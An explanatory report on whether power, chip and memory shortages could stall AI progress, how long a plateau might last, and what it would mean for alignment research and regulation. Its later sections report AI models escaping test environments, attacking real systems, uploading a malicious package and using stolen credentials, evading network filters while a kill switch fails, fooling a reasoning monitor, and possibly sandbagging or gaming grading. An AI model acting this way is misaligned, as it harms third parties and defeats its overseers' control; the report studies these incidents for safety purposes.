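AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In March 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 2 to 2.5 gigawatts, and Patel expected both to have at least 5 by the end of the year.

A new data centre needs a site, a grid connection and equipment, and any of these can delay it. In the United States, power plants that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centre developers have to negotiate with many of the same utilities, which may need to build new lines and substations before they can connect a data centre. In 2025, large transformers often took more than two years to arrive. Gas turbines are also scarce, and Patel says part of Google's 2026 spending is deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

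Local opposition can stop a project. By 2025, residents and local governments had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of US data centres, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Opponents commonly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. A developer can move to another site, but ordering equipment earlier won't solve the problem.

Patel nevertheless thinks the United States can supply enough power. More than 16 kinds of supplier can provide generation, according to 2ooks's (2026) summary, *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute*. A data centre that can't get a large turbine can use several small ones, ship engines or fuel cells. These may cost more per unit of electricity, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt of computing at roughly $10 billion a year. Using a gigawatt of power all year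 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $0.9 billion, so doubling the price of electricity would add less than a tenth to the rent.

Developers can also agree to use their own generators during the few hours when the grid is short of power, which may let a utility connect them sooner. And they can spread their chips over several sites.

Power shortages will delay individual data centres, and have probably delayed some already. A worldwide limit seems less likely because power can be supplied in many ways, whereas only one company makes EUV machines. The main risk is at very large single sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if the trends of 2019 to 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts. Few places could supply that much power by then.

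### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. They estimated four limits separately and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as it took to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

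| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (operations) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | a site of 1–5 gigawatts |
| Power, many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2–45 gigawatts in total |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for one run |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | text, images, audio and video |
| Latency (the minimum time per step) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | networks and batch sizes of the time |

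Two years later, the power assumption looks cautious. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 already had about 1.1 gigawatts of power, reaching the low end of the range for a single site four years early. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The chip forecast also looks reasonable. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. If the total doubled each year, which is slower than its recent growth, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030. A laboratory with 15% of that would have almost 100 million, about the study's central estimate for one training run. Sevilla and colleagues named packaging and HBM as the constraints of 2024 and expected manufacturers to expand both. They were right about packaging, but HBM is still in short supply.

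The data and latency limits are harder to check because training has changed. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, in which models produce their own training material, so the supply of human writing matters less than before. The latency limit is still at least 6,000 times the size of the largest known training run.

The study may have been least accurate about what developers would want. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 would have brought training runs to about 5 × 10^26 operations in mid-2025, which is what Grok 4 used. By mid-2026 the trend had reached 2 × 10^27, but Epoch AI knew of no run larger than Grok 4's. There may have been one, since companies keep many of their figures secret. Still, Anthropic's small training runs suggest that some developers could have trained larger models but chose to use their chips in other ways.

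Compute is scarce in 2026 even though no training run is near the study's limits. The study was about the largest single run, but companies are now short of the total compute they need for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Passing the study's four tests is therefore weaker evidence against a plateau than it seemed in 2024.

### How a shortage would reach the leading laboratories

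A chip shortage would affect the leading laboratories later than most other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they will need all of it in a little under four years. Because other companies also want chips, their growth would have to slow to the world's rate before 2030.

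Epoch AI doubts that the world could then speed up enough for the laboratories to keep growing fourfold. That growth would require spending on AI chips and data centres, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

If chip production stopped growing, total compute would still grow, because new chips add to the old ones. If the world's capacity has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, factories added 1.6 units for every unit in use at the start. If they kept adding that amount each year and no old chips wore out, capacity would rise 62% in the next year, 38% in the second and 28% in the third. A hard limit on EUV machines or memory would therefore slow the growth of compute over several years, with the strongest effect in the later ones.

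## At what level AI could stall, and for how long

If a hardware shortage slowed AI progress soon, AI would already be at a high level, because the best agents can finish some software tasks that take a person a work week. How long the plateau lasted would depend on how much more effective compute the next level of capability requires and how fast effective compute grows.

### The physical-headroom model

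*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes how AI software could become more capable than the available hardware can support. It rates capability from 0 (today's AI) to 1 (the limit of current research methods). It puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of important tasks, at 0.5, and superintelligence, which does far better on the same tasks, at 0.8.

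Physical headroom, F, is the compute available when software reaches AGI divided by the compute needed to run it. At a headroom of 2, there is twice as much as necessary. Superintelligence needs Q times as much compute as AGI. If available compute grows at a continuous rate g, the time from AGI-level software until hardware can run superintelligence is

wait = ln(Q/F) / g

Burtsev sets Q at 100 and g at 0.25, which is growth of about 28% a year. He combines these limits with a scenario in which software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence.

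| Headroom | Wait for the hardware, in years | Delay to superintelligence, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | none |
| 2 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | 7.7 |

These results agree with the three cases in the paper. At a headroom of 8, hardware stays ahead of software. At 2, it falls behind somewhere between the two levels, and at 0.75 it also delays AGI, by a little over a year.

Faster software progress makes the plateau longer in this model. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. With a headroom of 8, the hardware would still take ten years, so AI progress would be stalled for most of that time.

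Burtsev calls Q and g scenario assumptions rather than estimates. The growth rate looks far too low for the present, since the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. The model also assumes that each level requires a fixed amount of compute, although software that improved so quickly would probably need less compute to run as well. But Burtsev deliberately leaves out the effect of scarce compute on research, which would slow software improvement too.

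### How long a hundredfold increase would take

Suppose the next level needs 100 times today's effective compute. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, that would multiply time horizons by about eight, so agents that could handle tasks of one work week would be able to handle tasks of about two months.

The table shows how many years the increase would take. In the last column, algorithms start out improving sixfold a year, but their progress then depends on compute for experiments, as in Whitfill and colleagues' formula with λ and β both equal to 1.

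| Growth of compute | No better algorithms | Algorithms improve sixfold every year | Algorithms slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Same number of new chips each year | 161 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Burtsev's rate (28% a year) | 18 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| None | never | 2.6 | 55 |

How long a stall would last is uncertain mostly because it is unclear how algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year regardless of hardware, stopping all growth in compute would add less than a year to the wait. If improving them requires experiments that need compute, the same stop would lengthen the wait from about two years to 55. A software feedback loop with a strength of 0.6, roughly what the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply for today, would reduce the 55 years to about seven.

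The second row comes closest to the effect of a late lithography machine or a long memory shortage. The hundredfold increase then takes about five years instead of two. Effective compute would grow 5.4-fold in the first year, 2.8-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the fourth. Progress would slow but not come close to stopping, with time horizons doubling about once in the first year and less than once in each year after that.

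Mistakes about the growth rate matter more than mistakes about the current level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, calculated that AI would become able to complete one-month tasks 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double, but only 0.6 years later if current horizons were half as long as measured.

The last column may be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the extra benefit some algorithms get from larger training runs barely inflates measured progress. He guesses that companies compare each new model with a recent one, which leaves little time for growth in compute to affect the result. In his made-up example, a threefold gain becomes 2.5-fold when both sets of algorithms get the same compute. That correction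 is small, but it concerns how much an algorithm saves once it is found, and fewer experiments could still lead to fewer discoveries.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which labour and compute are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Even then, unlimited AI researchers working with today's compute could speed up software progress about 30-fold. That limit is too high to cause a plateau by itself. However, AI researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could never have unlimited AI researchers.

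Someone who expects a strong feedback loop soon will also expect a short delay. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping capabilities research at 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by only a year.

### What AI would still lack

AI that stalled near its present level would be very good at mathematics and programming but might still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their calculated chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in a row,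 averaged 86%.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. Users can plan around repeated errors more easily than random ones if they know where the errors occur.

Small error rates matter most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If progress stalled at this level, companies could have agents that often complete a week's work but still need a person to check it.

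Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. More chips for reasoning would therefore not reduce these mistakes much.

Two other visual tests support the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so switching to another company's model would often not help. Before *HumanSightBench* (2026) added GPT-6 Astra, all eight of its models failed the same 16% of questions in every run.

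But vision is improving quickly. On the vision questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% for consistency and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people correctly answered 91% of the questions they tried, but they had only one attempt at each, and nobody measured their consistency. Kelly and colleagues had also picked questions that earlier models got wrong. Users might plausibly experience a plateau as unreliability, but there is little sign that reliability has stopped improving.

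AI might also be unable to learn on the job. In the OECD slowdown scenario that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, AI systems in 2030 remember relevant facts and correct their errors in longer tasks. They still can't reliably learn new skills, and they handle physical work only in controlled places such as factories.

### Strong models that few people can use

A developer might build a much better model but lack the hardware to offer it widely. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest processors could together produce about 500 million tokens a second on long prompts. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second, that is enough for 10 million agents. If a model needed ten times as much hardware to run, the same processors could support only a million.

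Research would suffer much less than public use. A laboratory with a twentieth of this capacity could run 50,000 agents, five times as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. It could use them to develop better algorithms, including ones that make the model cheaper to run. Scarce capacity would lower the level AI reaches only where the best results take enormous numbers of attempts.

This kind of stall would probably be short. The world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a tenfold shortfall would close in about 18 months. The stall would last longer if customers used up the new capacity on existing models, which they might, since demand is growing rapidly.

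### If investors withdrew

AI could also stall because companies stop buying hardware that is available. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computing for a leading training run cost about $500 million, and projected that the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the resulting products don't earn enough, companies may sharply reduce their spending, and progress would depend more on algorithms. Better technology doesn't guarantee better earnings. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as expected from its extra compute.

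Unlike a late machine, a withdrawal of money would take away researchers' salaries as well as chips, so laboratories would find it harder to make up the loss with better algorithms. It would also cause shortages later, because ASML and the memory makers would cancel their expansions. If investors came back after two years, new machines could take another two years to produce chips, and a new factory could take four or five. But chips that failing companies had bought would become cheap, and the surviving laboratories could use them.

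The two causes could also combine. If a hardware delay made new models less impressive for a year or two, investors might leave before the missing part arrived. A delay that engineers could have ended in three years would then last longer for financial reasons.

### Whether progress would rebound

A plateau might end with a burst of progress. Algorithms would keep improving during a chip delay, and some of them work well only in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer's gain is 10- to 50-fold at large scale, while other compute-dependent improvements did little for small models or even harmed them. Laboratories could collect such methods during the delay and benefit from several at once when the chips arrived, which would add to the overhang of stored-up progress.

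The hardware part of the rebound would be moderate. If compute stayed flat for three years instead of growing 2.5-fold a year, laboratories would have a sixteenth of the compute they had planned. If they then got all the missing compute in one day, time horizons would lengthen about 3.5-fold by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, which is six or seven months of progress at the present pace.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for rebounds in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest case was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during that time. Once drivers could get them, the record rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend.

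However, AI Impacts was asking about government bans, under which chips would keep improving while AI stood still. A hardware delay would hold up the chips too. Optical fibre is a better match. Its progress paused because the next generation needed three changes to work together, and then it caught up with the earlier trend and stayed on it for at least a decade. AI Impacts set this case aside because the pause had a technical cause, but a stall caused by a late complementary technology would have one too.

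Progress does not always rebound when a delayed technology arrives. In chipmaking, transistor density did not leap when EUV lithography arrived, because multiple patterning had already delivered much of the gain. A good workaround leaves less for the delayed technology to add, so a rebound is most likely after the delays that slowed progress most.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of what happens after a laboratory stops making larger training runs for a while. In one, the laboratory later catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old pace and stays behind. The post places the truth somewhere in between, partly because laboratories learn from each step. A run of 10^28 operations would go better for a team that had already done one of 10^27. A delay would also deprive a laboratory of the money, staff and data that better models bring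 in.

Some arguments that AI progress would rebound after a ban don't apply to a hardware delay. The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that, until there is evidence, people should doubt that a rebound could outweigh the delay that caused it. A reply to the essay objects that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. A reader of AI Impacts likewise expects AI to be an exception because compute will keep getting cheaper. Both objections assume that chips keep improving, which a hardware delay would prevent.

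The speed of a rebound also depends on which part was late. Chips lacking only a grid connection can run as soon as the power comes on. A new lithography machine has to be installed and then process wafers for months before it adds much to the world's stock of chips, so its effect would be spread over several years.

### Telling a plateau from a pause

A few months without a model release are weak evidence that AI progress has stalled. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to customers.

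| Sign of a plateau | Time it takes to show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of chips, memory and machines stop growing | one or two quarters | buyers may simply want less |
| Pretraining loss stops falling | one or two new models | it misses reinforcement learning |
| Scores on a capability index flatten | six months to over a year | one unusually large model |
| Time horizons stop growing | about a year | the test runs out of hard tasks |

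Hardware deliveries give the earliest warning of a stall, because laboratories need time to turn chips into better models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. A drop in the share of compute used for research would be another early sign.

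Pretraining loss can show progress in models the public hasn't seen, but Kaplan points out that it doesn't include the gains from reinforcement learning.

An index of many benchmarks covers both stages of training but has wide margins of error. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's models were gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's own similar index, according to a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. If the two scales are comparable, the interval is as wide as about half a year of progress at that rate. Epoch AI dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024 using data that included a model from November 2025, 19 months later. A slowdown of similar size could take as long to confirm.

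A single model can wrongly suggest that AI progress is speeding up or stalling. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far above the company's earlier trend, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above that trend. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company that makes such a jump gets some of its future progress early, and may then seem to stall until its compute catches up.

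A stall would have to last about a year to show up in time horizons. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the present pace. Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few harder tasks. Without new tasks, every stronger model would have received the same estimate.

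Even a clear bend in a graph of AI progress would need interpreting. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure with equal steps, like the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from 50% to 55%. A plateau would be stronger evidence of a stall if it appeared on several unrelated measures, including tests of real work, and lasted for more than a year.

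In late 2026, the supply of new AI chips is growing much more slowly than in 2023, but time horizons are lengthening faster than before. This would be consistent with the start of a hardware slowdown that has yet to affect capability, but also with better algorithms making up for the slower growth in chips.

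## What a plateau would give alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and accept human oversight. Each new level of capability brings new problems, and the research window is the time available to solve them before the next level arrives. A hardware shortage would lengthen that window. In the earlier example of a hundredfold increase in effective compute, the window would last about five years instead of two if factories kept adding the same number of chips each year. Some kinds of alignment work would gain much more than others from the extra three years.

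### Time, models and chips

Some alignment research mainly needs calendar time. Training a researcher takes years, and a study of how two years of relying on AI affects an organisation takes two years. Interpreting an existing model or building good tests for it also takes time, though more staff can speed that up.

Other work has to wait for a more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long tasks. In limited use by staff, it failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. Some of its actions looked acceptable one at a time but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the incidents. Researchers with only older models would have struggled to write those tests.

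A third kind of work needs chips, such as training models in different ways to compare the results and using AI to monitor other AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. On a fixed number of chips, monitored models could therefore do about 17% less work.

A chip shortage would affect safety teams too, but the extra time would partly make up for it. The table is based on the assumption that a safety team always gets the same share of a laboratory's chips, and the team's present supply is set at 1.

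| | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Same number of new chips each year |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the next level | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Team's supply after 2.2 years | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Total over the whole window, in years of today's supply | 7.1 | 13.1 |

After two years the team would have less than a third of the chips it had expected. But over the whole window it would do about 1.8 times as much computing. It would lose that advantage if its share fell by nearly half, which could happen if the laboratory prioritized paying customers.

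### What Anthropic learned from four incidents

Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows how much a few weeks of study can change researchers' understanding. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were given a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic initially said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation.

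In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Researchers reran the model from points within the incident and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more willing to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

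Nobody needed a more capable model for this work, so a plateau would leave more time for it. The investigation also used a lot of AI labour. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a January break-in, which the company found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

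Finding a remedy was harder. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, though adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models differ in other ways too, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from alignment work. They also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes such test results harder to trust.

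### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and monitored more of them. Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, had to wait until they met the new standards. In this case, with usable computing in short supply, OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure systems first.

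The changes were not enough. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

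OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and kept frontier training entirely off the internet when it resumed. It had used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the few services that still had outside connections, and the agents got through nearly all of them, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026) reports. OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

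These changes mostly limit what a misaligned model can do. They don't make it better aligned. OpenAI cited the current state of alignment research as one reason for training offline, and it planned a new training run with more alignment work for the model that had escaped. The company also wants written evidence of safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this evidence would form a safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that standard an aspiration.

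An eleven-day pause was long enough to repair filters and switches, which engineers already know how to build. No pause so far has been long enough to show whether alignment itself improves when researchers have more time, but a plateau of several years would test this.

### When a delay is worth most

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a delay does the most good just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and can't be sure their methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can probe it, adjust it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress and several years of moderate progress. After that, he expects progress to be very slow because researchers will have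 solved the easier problems.

A simpler version of the model assumes steady progress. If the chance of catastrophe starts at p and falls by a fraction g each year, it is p × (1 − g)^t after t years. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing and disease. A catastrophe would kill everyone at once. The delay that gives existing people the longest expected lives is then

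best delay = ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is −ln(1 − g). If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 20%, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and the formulas give these results for a delay.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk after three years | Life expectancy with a three-year delay | Best delay, in years |
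|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1,079 | none |
| 10% | 15% | 1,112 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 10% | 1,169 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1,269 | 2.6 |

A three-year plateau helps in this model only if safety work reduces the risk by more than about 11% a year. Below that rate, the deaths that occur during the wait outweigh the gain in safety.

The model leaves out future generations. Someone who counts them would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. Bostrom set that analysis aside, and wrote in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue it is correct to count only existing people. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

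Bostrom's argument implies that a hardware plateau beginning now would come too early. It would lengthen the period before AGI, when safety work progresses only moderately, and in several of his scenarios the best policy is to move through that period faster and slow down later. However, his model assumes distinct periods of safety progress rather than measuring them, and the line between them is less sharp than the model suggests. Current systems already break out of test environments and help investigate such incidents, so researchers may be getting some of the safety gains that the model expects only once AGI exists.

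### Turning AI on the alignment problem

A plateau would be more valuable if AI could do much of the research. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety research, risk evaluation and people's ability to hold back dangerous development, but not yet capable enough to overpower humanity despite the precautions in place. He doubts that the sweet spot would last long and suggests slowing down there. A hardware shortage at that stage would lengthen it without anyone having to agree to slow down.

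But AI may not be in the sweet spot for every skill at once. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* accepts a single level of capability as a simple model but points out that safety depends on much else. By August, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, but models produced no useful evaluation designs in METR's November tests. If AI stalled in that state, it would be dangerous in cybersecurity but weak at some of the work safety researchers need from it.

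Carlsmith names three basic worries about relying on AI for safety work, and extra time would affect each one differently.

People may be unable to tell whether the AI's research is good. With more time, they can check results, repeat experiments and compare several systems. Anthropic's incidents show that the problem is real. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

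AI systems may also deliberately do worse on safety research than on other work. Extra years help only if researchers learn to detect this. Otherwise they would collect more bad results. The third worry is that an AI able to do the research could also act on its own against people's wishes. A longer plateau gives the AI more opportunities to do so, but also gives engineers more time to secure the systems it runs on.

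Laboratories could also use the same AI researchers to improve capabilities. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discusses automating alignment research in more detail, but a laboratory would still have to choose how much of its AI labour to devote to it. During a chip shortage, better algorithms would be the main way to get ahead of rivals, so laboratories would be strongly tempted to use that labour for capabilities.

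### Reasons the extra years might achieve little

The failures that matter most may appear only in more capable systems, in which case researchers would spend the plateau on the wrong problems. OpenAI's model for long tasks failed in new ways, which is evidence for this. Anthropic's incidents are evidence against it, because the company had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its earlier models, and it considers the break-ins more severe cases of the same problems. Work on present models would therefore probably help with some later failures. But even though Anthropic knew about the milder forms, its tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

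Attention and funding may also decline. If AI seemed to have stopped improving, donors and governments might turn to other concerns, and laboratories might decide that safety staff were less urgent than cheaper models. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early can seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, and that those who warned of danger lose credibility if nothing terrible happens. A plateau could have the same effects. Existing AI would still cause incidents, though, and customers would still want agents that don't damage their systems. That would give companies a reason to pay for reliability, but much less reason to study problems that only future AI would have.

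An overhang could also end the plateau suddenly. If several improvements arrived together, researchers who had spent three years on methods suited to one level of capability might have to deal with the next level within months. They would still have the staff and tools they built up during the plateau. How well prepared they were would depend on whether they had tested their methods on models of several sizes, since a method that works on only one model may fail on its successor.

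### Christiano's three-year warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

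The effect of a plateau on this risk depends on how much AI still has to improve before it could take over. In the model behind the earlier hundredfold example, effective compute would grow about 460-fold over the next three years if compute kept growing at its present rate, but about 32-fold if factories only kept adding the same number of chips each year. The slower growth would push a takeover beyond the three years if a takeover required an increase between 32-fold and 460-fold. If a tenfold increase were enough, AI would reach the dangerous level in about 19 months instead of 12, and the three-year risk would hardly change.

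A plateau would delay the danger but wouldn't remove it. Laboratories would keep using reinforcement learning on the chips they had, so models would keep learning to game their grading. The total risk would fall only if researchers used the delay to find better ways to reward models or to notice when a high score didn't reflect good work.

### A plateau compared with a chosen pause

Bostrom describes three kinds of deliberate pause. A leading developer can use up its lead on extra precautions, a government can impose a moratorium, or several countries can agree on one.

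| | Hardware plateau | One developer's pause | Government or international pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the time | everyone, including teams working on capabilities | the developer's own safety teams | researchers wherever the rules apply |
| Whether people can foresee the end | roughly, from factory schedules | partly, since it can last only until a rival catches up | yes if the rules set a date, but it could become permanent |
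| Whether it holds rivals back equally | no, those with the most chips lose least | no, rivals carry on | only if governments can enforce it |
| Whether test results can change its length | no | yes | if the rules allow it |

The last row describes a serious weakness of a plateau. Bostrom finds that a developer does better by using safety tests to decide when to launch than by fixing a date in advance, because it can wait longer if the results are worrying and launch sooner if they are reassuring. A plateau caused by a late lithography machine would end when engineers finished the machine, regardless of the test results.

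A voluntary pause is harder to start than one forced by a hardware shortage. In August Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September it was calling for a coordinated and verifiable slowdown in frontier development. OpenAI also wants laboratories to act jointly with government backing, as it says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. But rivals that agree to slow down can face legal trouble. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. A hardware shortage requires no agreement, and laboratories can't evade it by training models in secret because they lack the chips.

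A shortage could also make it easier for the leading developer to pause voluntarily. Bostrom puts its lead at a few months, which limits how long it can stop without falling behind. If a shortage halved everyone's speed, a three-month lead would become a six-month lead. The leader could then spend four months studying a new model before deploying it and still be ahead.

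## What a plateau would mean for the timing of AI rules

A hardware plateau would give both researchers and legislators more time. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) explained why timing is so difficult for legislators, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

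*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology's effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economic and social lives. The technology therefore tends to become harder to control as people learn what harm it does.

A plateau could ease the dilemma because research on the effects of AI would still describe the systems in use when it was published. At the present pace, a regulator who spends two years studying a model's effects will publish findings about a system that developers have long since replaced.

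But companies and public services would keep building existing models into their work during a plateau, perhaps faster than before, because buyers would have less reason to wait for a better model. Collingridge names entrenched positions, competition, lead times and scale as reasons why mature technologies are hard to change, and all of them apply to AI. For example, if a government acted in the third year of a plateau, companies might already have paid for factories due to open in the fifth.

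Adoption also differs between countries. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries with little AI use could learn from those with more while their own systems were still easy to change.

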